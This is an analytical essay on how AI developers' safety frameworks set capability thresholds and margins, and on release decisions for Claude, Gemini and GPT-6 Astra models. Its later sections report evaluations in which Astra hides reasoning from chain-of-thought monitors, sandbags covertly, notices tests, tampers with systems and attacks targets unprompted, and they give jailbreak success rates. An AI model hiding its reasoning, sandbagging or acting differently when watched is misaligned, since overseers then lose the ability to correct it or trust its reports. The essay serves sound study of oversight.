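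Critics object both to how Anthropic dropped the promise and to what replaced it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready before the next level, which is a natural reading of the text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi lists the commitments he thinks Anthropic has abandoned, including a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that he expected large changes, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has a point that a company shouldn't keep a bad rule just because it promised to, but a promise to stop is worth little if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

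### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI has no equivalent of the 6x buffer. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

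OpenAI can therefore release a High model without arguing that it has a safety margin, if the model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders decide whether they are, on the advice of an internal safety group. The framework's "sufficiently" is vague in the same way as Anthropic's "sufficiently far", because OpenAI gives no figure for the risk that may remain. OpenAI expects severe harm to become more likely already at High, so the gap between High and Critical is not a safety margin.

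In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite that would replace this version of its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the new text.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to keeping an explicit margin. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. In the September 2025 version, the company pairs these levels with alert thresholds on its tests. A model that passes an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing, so the company has to prepare a response.

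Google DeepMind has also dropped its numerical testing intervals. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and to design its tests with an adequate safety buffer. Later versions promise regular testing without those figures. Two companies have now replaced similar numbers with judgement, which suggests that the numbers were hard to work with, though the companies may also have had other reasons.

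xAI went the other way and published a number for deployment. Under its framework of August 2025, a model may give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The testers first ask the model neutral questions to find out what it believes. They then give it a reason to lie, such as instructions to promote a product, and check whether it contradicts that belief.

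The rule is easy to check, which is an advantage over "sufficiently minimize". But it limits how a model tends to behave, so passing it reveals little about how much damage the model could do. It also has no visible margin. If a model lied on 49% of 1,000 independent questions, it would pass, even though the standard error would be about 1.6 points and there would be roughly a one in four chance that its true rate was above 50%. A limit's precision also doesn't justify where it is set, so xAI would need to explain why a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure is safe.

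### What the frameworks say about rivals

In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' models as a reason to relax its own safeguards. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. A model could move to a lower safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find by means other than language models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that other models posing a catastrophic risk did not make it "acceptable for ours to". It envisaged loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

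The exception was wider by version 2.2. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

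The last condition stops OpenAI from copying the most careless company in the field, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, and OpenAI is at 80 when a rival releases a comparable model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 50 and still be more protective than the rival. Another company with the same clause could then cite both of them to justify lowering its own safeguards. The requirement not to increase the overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase.

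Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, reverses the burden of proof. An appendix says the company will delay developing or deploying its most capable models in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

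The most likely situation lies between the two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless or secretive. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case, though since April 2026 it has said it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to loosen a rule, as an exception, if a rival was dangerous. Now the rule applies only if Anthropic can establish certain facts about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

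Anthropic adds to the usual case for counting marginal risk by arguing that a careful company that stops also loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. When it relies on marginal risk, Anthropic requires itself to describe how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

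These conditions make the reasoning visible, but they don't limit the total risk. If three leading companies each conclude that the other two will go ahead anyway, all three can be right, and all three will release models that none would have released alone.

### Revisions and the releases that followed

The table lists Anthropic's revisions, with the changes that bear on thresholds and margins and the reasons that the company gave for them.

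| Version and date | Main change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Drops the 6x buffer and requires evidence that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
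| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Removes more kinds of insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | The main threats don't depend on theft by insiders |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Separates the company's plans from its advice to the industry | The overall risk depends on several developers |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research | Readers found the wording unclear |
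| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | None given |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. The policy already did not require ASL-3 security to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from stealing a model's weights. The revision extended this exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded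 model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards is more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

Both points are plausible, but neither is decisive. A single theft could put a model's weights on the internet, where many people could use the model without safeguards. Karnofsky has since written that some staff had understood the standard to cover sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that meeting it on that reading would have been unrealistic in the time available. So the revision may have corrected a misunderstanding, removed a requirement that the company was about to miss, or both.

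Version 3.3 took effect two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model reaches the threshold only if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

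Anthropic's revision made one part of the threshold stricter and another looser. The company now counts weapons comparable to COVID-19, so a smaller catastrophe is enough. But a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing the specialist would plausibly have crossed the threshold as worded in February, but not as worded in May. Anthropic says the new text follows the threat more closely, but that doesn't explain why help that falls short of replacing an expert should matter less than it did in February.

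The threshold for automated research has changed more often. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which concerned the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. It also said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework dropped that threshold and kept one for much greater acceleration of research, alongside another for models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them.

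Version 3.4 narrowed the remaining research threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI systems do enough of the research to restore the usual rate. Anthropic wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed based on that acceleration alone, because overall progress hasn't sped up and the trend may simply continue. A model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would still cross it.

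The dates can't show why Anthropic made these changes. A company learns most about its thresholds while preparing a release, so honest corrections and convenient ones would tend to appear at the same time. Knowing when staff first proposed each change, and what test results they had seen by then, would help tell the two apart. Anthropic's public changelog compares the texts and gives reasons for the changes, but it doesn't include this information.

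### What the texts can't show about conduct

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. The median score was about 18%. The most common gaps included a lack of numerical limits on risk and clear thresholds for pausing development. Without these, a company can't show how much margin it has.

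A low score is good evidence that a company has promised little or made vague promises, but weaker evidence that it behaves dangerously, because it may take precautions that it never wrote down. The study also predates version 3.0, so it assesses an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced.

A strictly worded framework can also be misleading. The public could not have learned from version 1.0 that Anthropic had failed to establish its buffer in one area, and found out only because the company disclosed it. OpenAI had a framework in place when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when it trains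 its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing.

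## Releases where the developer said margin remained or a crossing was unproven

Anthropic and Google have released several models without being able to say how far they were from a threshold. Sometimes the company added safeguards because of this uncertainty, and sometimes it released the model with the safeguards it already had. Test scores don't fully explain the difference. Anthropic added protections for one model that scored a tenth below a limit it had set, but it judged that another model, whose score was even closer to the relevant limit, hadn't crossed the next threshold up.

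### The buffer that Anthropic hadn't measured

Anthropic failed to establish its 6x buffer in one area of risk, as the previous section described. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic judged the risk minimal because progress had been smooth, but added that it might need numerical predictions in future.

If ability rises steadily, a model well below a threshold probably won't cross it in one training run. This inference holds only if the company knows how capable the model was before the run, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same review that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

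An earlier estimate suggests the distance wasn't obviously large. In May 2024, Anthropic reported its teams' informal guess that three more months of elicitation work (better prompting and tools), with no further pretraining, had a roughly 30% chance of pushing the model past at least one warning level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those levels were set below the point of real concern, and an Anthropic employee warned readers not to put much confidence in the figure, which partly reflected uncertainty about what the next tests would be. Still, if the company thought the chance was that high, it had good reason to measure how much room remained between the warning levels and the point of real concern.

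Anthropic's judgement that the risk was minimal may well have been right, but it rested on general experience of how models improve. The 6x figure did not support that judgement in the area where nobody had checked that the buffer existed.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released two models at the same time, with different levels of protection. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

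The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without a model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%.

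Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8x and increase significantly at 5x or more. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70x and Opus 4's was 2.53x, both within the acceptable range. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out a crossing, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards.

That was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic reported the internet-only group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true average was 20%, Opus 4's uplift would be 3.15x, and if it was 12%, the uplift would be 5.25x. The trial was also badly suited to proving a model dangerous, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4x. Anthropic did, however, have a separate cut-off based on raw scores.

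The safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They were ready because Anthropic had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous model to protect its next most advanced one even if it hadn't yet established that the safeguards were necessary.

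Anthropic described applying the safeguards to Opus 4 as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allowed, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. That description slightly understates Anthropic's obligation. Its policy required the safeguards because, by its own account, the company had not determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.

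The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to assess. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 because it performed much like its predecessor when Deloitte's experts probed it for dangerous help, and because its uplift was lower. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27.

Other results were less reassuring. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out a crossing, a score above 80% would indicate one, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic wrote that it believed the model was still below the 80% mark, which was true, but the scores were too high to rule out a crossing. The company had other evaluations, including the uplift trial, but it had run that trial on an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, and the result was about as imprecise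 as the one for Opus 4. If the internet-only group's true average was 15%, Sonnet 4's uplift would be exactly 2.8x.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was quite sceptical that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4, or even weaker models, had crossed the threshold. He pointed out that models already did substantially better than expert virologists on some of the best available tests. Under its policy, Anthropic was also supposed to allow for any extra performance a realistic attacker could get from the model.

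Greenblatt was worried that Anthropic's security for Opus 4 might have fallen short of the company's own standard for a time, but he didn't think this was a very big deal. One reason was that the policy required stronger security only after Anthropic decided that a model had crossed the threshold, so the threshold was supposed to leave some margin.

This is fair up to a point, but the conservatism can't serve every purpose at once. If it is meant to cover the time between detecting a crossing and installing better security, it has already been used up when nobody detects that a model has crossed. Greenblatt's view that the stakes were still fairly low is also relative, since he guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year.

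### Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had to rule out two higher thresholds. It decided the model had crossed neither, but said ruling them out with confidence was increasingly difficult.

A model would cross the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Anthropic had previously ruled this out with benchmarks made up of short tasks from such a job. Failing these tasks shows that a model is below the threshold, but a model that passes them might still be unable to do the whole job.

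The argument that margin remained no longer helped with Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604 on one group of research tasks where Anthropic had set a limit of 0.6. The model also exceeded most of the limits in another group, some of them easily. Its best attempt at speeding up a piece of code made it run 252 times as fast as the original, against a limit of 100. It stayed just under the limit on a set of hard software problems, solving 21 of 45 when the limit was more than half.

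Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 employees who used Opus 4.5 heavily, and none believed that it could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic said the model would struggle to stay on course for several weeks, work with colleagues, and judge what mattered in a wider situation. It also said that Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" the benchmark limits. That description fits the result of 0.604 but not the result of 252.

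The survey was useful evidence because people who work with a model all day see failures that a test lasting a few hours would miss, and the missing abilities were the kind that are hard to put in a benchmark. But the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the survey. A question about complete replacement also reveals little about how close the model was to that point. All 18 could correctly say no whether the model was three years or three months from being able to do the job. Half of them said it had at least doubled their productivity.

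The policy still required models to be "sufficiently far" below each threshold. Yet Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and gives it tools) "may not be very far away" from this threshold. This makes the model's pass look narrow, though it doesn't prove that the model failed the policy's test.

The biological threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and set two warning signs in advance: an uplift above 2x, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. The experts who used Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97x and made 5.8 critical errors on average. Their score was 0.668, and a score of 0.678 would have brought the uplift to 2x. In separate conversations with the model, a biosecurity specialist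 found some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning.

In the earlier trial, Opus 4 reached 90% of its 2.8x limit, and Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out a crossing. Opus 4.5 reached 98% of its 2x limit, and Anthropic concluded that it hadn't crossed, though it admitted that the finding was "less clear" than it would like. Anthropic had some reason to treat the models differently. It had defined 2.8x as the most uplift it could accept, but described 2x as highly conservative and only a signal of growing ability. It also pointed out that a single critical error would probably ruin a protocol. But all the participants in the Opus 4 trial had made critical errors too, and Anthropic still hadn't ruled out a crossing.

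### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage risk report

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it made compliance with its own policy depend less on its judgment of whether a model had crossed the AI research threshold. The policy required a model past that threshold to have ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and an argument that the risk from the model pursuing goals of its own was acceptable. Anthropic promised to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it would comply whether or not those models had crossed the threshold.

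Anthropic did not produce a full report for Opus 4.5 and relied instead on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4, which described the risk as of summer 2025. A preliminary audit found that Opus 4.5 misbehaved less often, so Anthropic strongly believed it could make at least as strong a case for the newer model. That is plausible, but a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves and may be better at hiding it. In discussing a biology test, Anthropic had warned that comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect" that hides the crossing of an important threshold.

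The promise came due in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. By then the benchmarks were of little further use. In one experimental set-up, the code in the optimisation task became 427 times as fast, against the same limit of 100. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi was harsher. He thought Anthropic had acknowledged the confusion and then proceeded "on the basis of vibes". He accepted that barely passing a test can be a valid defence but added that "thresholds exist for a reason".

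The sabotage report instead assessed whether Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Because this is a claim about residual risk, it could hold even if the model had crossed the capability threshold. That makes it a better basis for release than a narrow judgment about whether the model can do somebody's job.

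This justification depends on being able to tell how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage, though not by enough to affect its decision to deploy the model with ASL-3 safeguards. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR worried most about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

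METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing in March, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model in February, and a company that needs such evidence to be confident can get it only by releasing the model.

Despite these criticisms, thezvi thought that releasing Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards was correct. He was worried that the process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Opus 5 didn't cross its automated-research threshold and wasn't close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff. But Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold by then, so this judgment didn't settle how close Opus 4.6 had been to that threshold.

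### Google's alerts and the Deep Think update

Bengio and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google model to set off the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risks, and that Google added mitigations in response. Neither this alert nor the earlier one for cyberattacks was a finding that the model had reached the critical level.

Setting an alert below the critical level is a good use of a margin, because the company acts while it still has some room. But outsiders can't tell from an alert how much room is left. If one model sets it off, a more capable successor probably will too, and the public gets the same message about both. To know whether the successor is still safely below the critical level, outsiders would need a result that distinguishes the two models.

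Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think raised the more basic question of whether the company had evaluated the new system at all. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about a problem. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

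Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the most detailed criticism, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its testing. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

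That inference is plausible but unproven. A high puzzle score also doesn't show that a model can help anyone build a weapon, and some of the gain could have come from longer reasoning. If Google carried out further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update and failed only to publish the results.

Google's first reply is still a poor argument. Even if the underlying model was unchanged, the older evaluation tested Gemini 3 Pro without the new mode, which makes it much better at reasoning. A margin has to cover later improvements of this kind. By relying on the old evaluation, Google assumed the old margin was wide enough for the new system, but it gave no figure in either reply to support that.

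### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company treated the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and so accepted that it had crossed the lower threshold. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

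These statements are consistent because a revision two weeks earlier had narrowed the threshold, so that significant help no longer counted as a crossing unless the model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. The February wording covered extremely destructive weapons. If the help Anthropic found extends to those weapons, Mythos 5 would plausibly have crossed the threshold under that wording.

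The phrase "without safeguards" means that Anthropic wasn't claiming its customers could get this help. It described Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, as its most capable general-access model. The case for release therefore depended heavily on filters and limited access, the usual justification for releasing a dangerous model. The claim that the model was below the higher threshold gave little extra assurance, since Anthropic had limited confidence in it.

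### When doubt led to safeguards and when it led to release

Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think received extra safeguards because their developers were unsure whether the models had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI also activated its High-capability safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking without definitive evidence that either system had reached that level. None of these companies needed a sound argument that their models remained below the threshold by some margin, because they were not asking anyone to rely on that margin.

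In the other cases, the developer released the model because it judged that the model was still below the threshold. The table shows whether these cases meet the four conditions for a sound margin argument from the theory section.

| Case | Quantified beforehand? | New evidence that reduced the doubt? | What else the margin had to cover | Known limit on the model's ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
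| Buffer of 2024 | Yes, but unmeasured in one area | No | Weak elicitation | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, for most tests | Some, partly from an earlier version | Delay in adding security | Partly, since the stronger Opus 4 was far below the next level |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, but the model reached several limits | A staff survey | Better scaffolding after release | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, but most tests had stopped being informative | A staff survey | Better scaffolding after release | No |
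| Deep Think update | No figure in Google's replies | Google cited evaluations but gave no results | Errors in testing Gemini 3 Pro | No figure in Google's replies |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Only described in words | No, the judgement became less clear | Poor knowledge of how attackers would work | Only described in words |

Sonnet 4 comes closest to meeting the conditions. The margin argument for Opus 4.6 is weak, but the sabotage report separately supported its release.

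The burden of taking precautions may explain more of the pattern than the test results do. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4 and expected them to need only moderate extra computing, so it could assume the worst without much difficulty. For the AI research threshold, assuming the worst meant writing a report, which it also agreed to do. If it had treated Opus 4.5 as past the threshold for state weapons programmes, it would have needed a level of protection above ASL-3, and its staff have described the pressure that such requirements created. There are too few cases to establish this. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since the higher thresholds involve secret state programmes that Anthropic says it doesn't understand well, and the tests for them are therefore bound to be harder to interpret.

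## Releases after a threshold was reached, and models held back

A developer that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may find, after more testing, that it has. The developer then has to hold the model back or justify the release without claiming that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to release in 27 days

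OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

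OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

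OpenAI never seems to have seriously considered keeping Astra from the public. On 10 August, three weeks before OpenAI settled whether the model was Critical, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release it. OpenAI had told the public this before it knew how dangerous the model was or how well the new safeguards would work, although its framework does allow release once the safeguards are sufficient, and a company can reasonably expect its engineers to solve a problem.

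On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release.

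OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some evidence that the model had not reached the Critical threshold. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue that the crossing was unproven, but it treated the threshold as crossed and accepted the stricter duties that followed.

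### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards did this for two risks: a malicious user getting Astra to attack well-defended systems, and Astra attacking something without anyone's permission.

OpenAI's most prominent figure on misuse by malicious users comes from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%.

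The comparison favours Astra. OpenAI generated the prompts with automated attackers that it had instructed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra can't have memorised that attacker's methods. OpenAI also tested Astra without the classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product, and those classifiers should stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

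OpenAI has to rely heavily on classifiers and bans because refusals alone can't stop a determined attacker, who will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough illustration, since real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and OpenAI can ban them.

The evidence on the model together with its safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. Four outside firms attacked this combined system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. It also accepts that any model of this kind will probably have some jailbreaks that work across many different requests, so it aims to ensure that finding them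 takes a lot of time and resources.

Risk can rise even when safeguards fail less often, if each failure becomes more dangerous. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, about 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34. In OpenAI's test using software like that in its internal systems, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. If a successful jailbreak of Astra is 2.5 times as damaging, the risk has roughly halved, because a fifth as many prompts succeed. If it is ten times as damaging, the risk has roughly doubled. Neither ratio measures damage, so the change in risk is still unknown. OpenAI therefore can't establish that the safeguards are sufficient just by showing that they are better than last time.

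The limits on access are a stronger part of OpenAI's case. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. Most customers therefore get a model that is far less useful to an attacker, and much of the remaining risk depends on how well OpenAI vets defenders and whether a criminal can take over one of their accounts. OpenAI requires extra account security for Daybreak Blue. At launch, it gave access for advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

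### A model that is harder to monitor

To keep Astra from attacking anything on its own, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, training that makes the model behave as its developers and users intend. OpenAI also uses a monitoring system that checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers). If the system detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes, because it runs while the model is working. For some kinds of request from software developers, the system can raise an alert but can't pause anything.

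OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers tested how often each model followed instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with this ability could keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that the monitor reads.

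OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This affects every capability threshold, because developers set their safety margins to cover ordinary testing errors, and a model that hides its abilities could cause an error larger than the margin. There is no evidence that Astra has sandbagged without instructions.

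Monitoring worked better against sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to tamper secretly with a copy of the company's systems, a monitor built for that setting, with access to everything the model did, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's general monitoring system, the one it uses in practice, did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company gave each model extremely hard hacking problems and placed decoy systems nearby that the model was not allowed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, in which GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra 34.

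Part of the drop in flags may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor couldn't see. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, and it says elsewhere that Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information. The decoy test largely avoids this problem because an attack leaves traces in the model's actions, but Astra may behave better when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

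In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated exercises without being asked to. Other AI models simulated every system that Astra attacked, and Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. The result is better evidence of what the underlying model might do if the other safeguards failed than of how the deployed product behaves, because that product has the classifiers.

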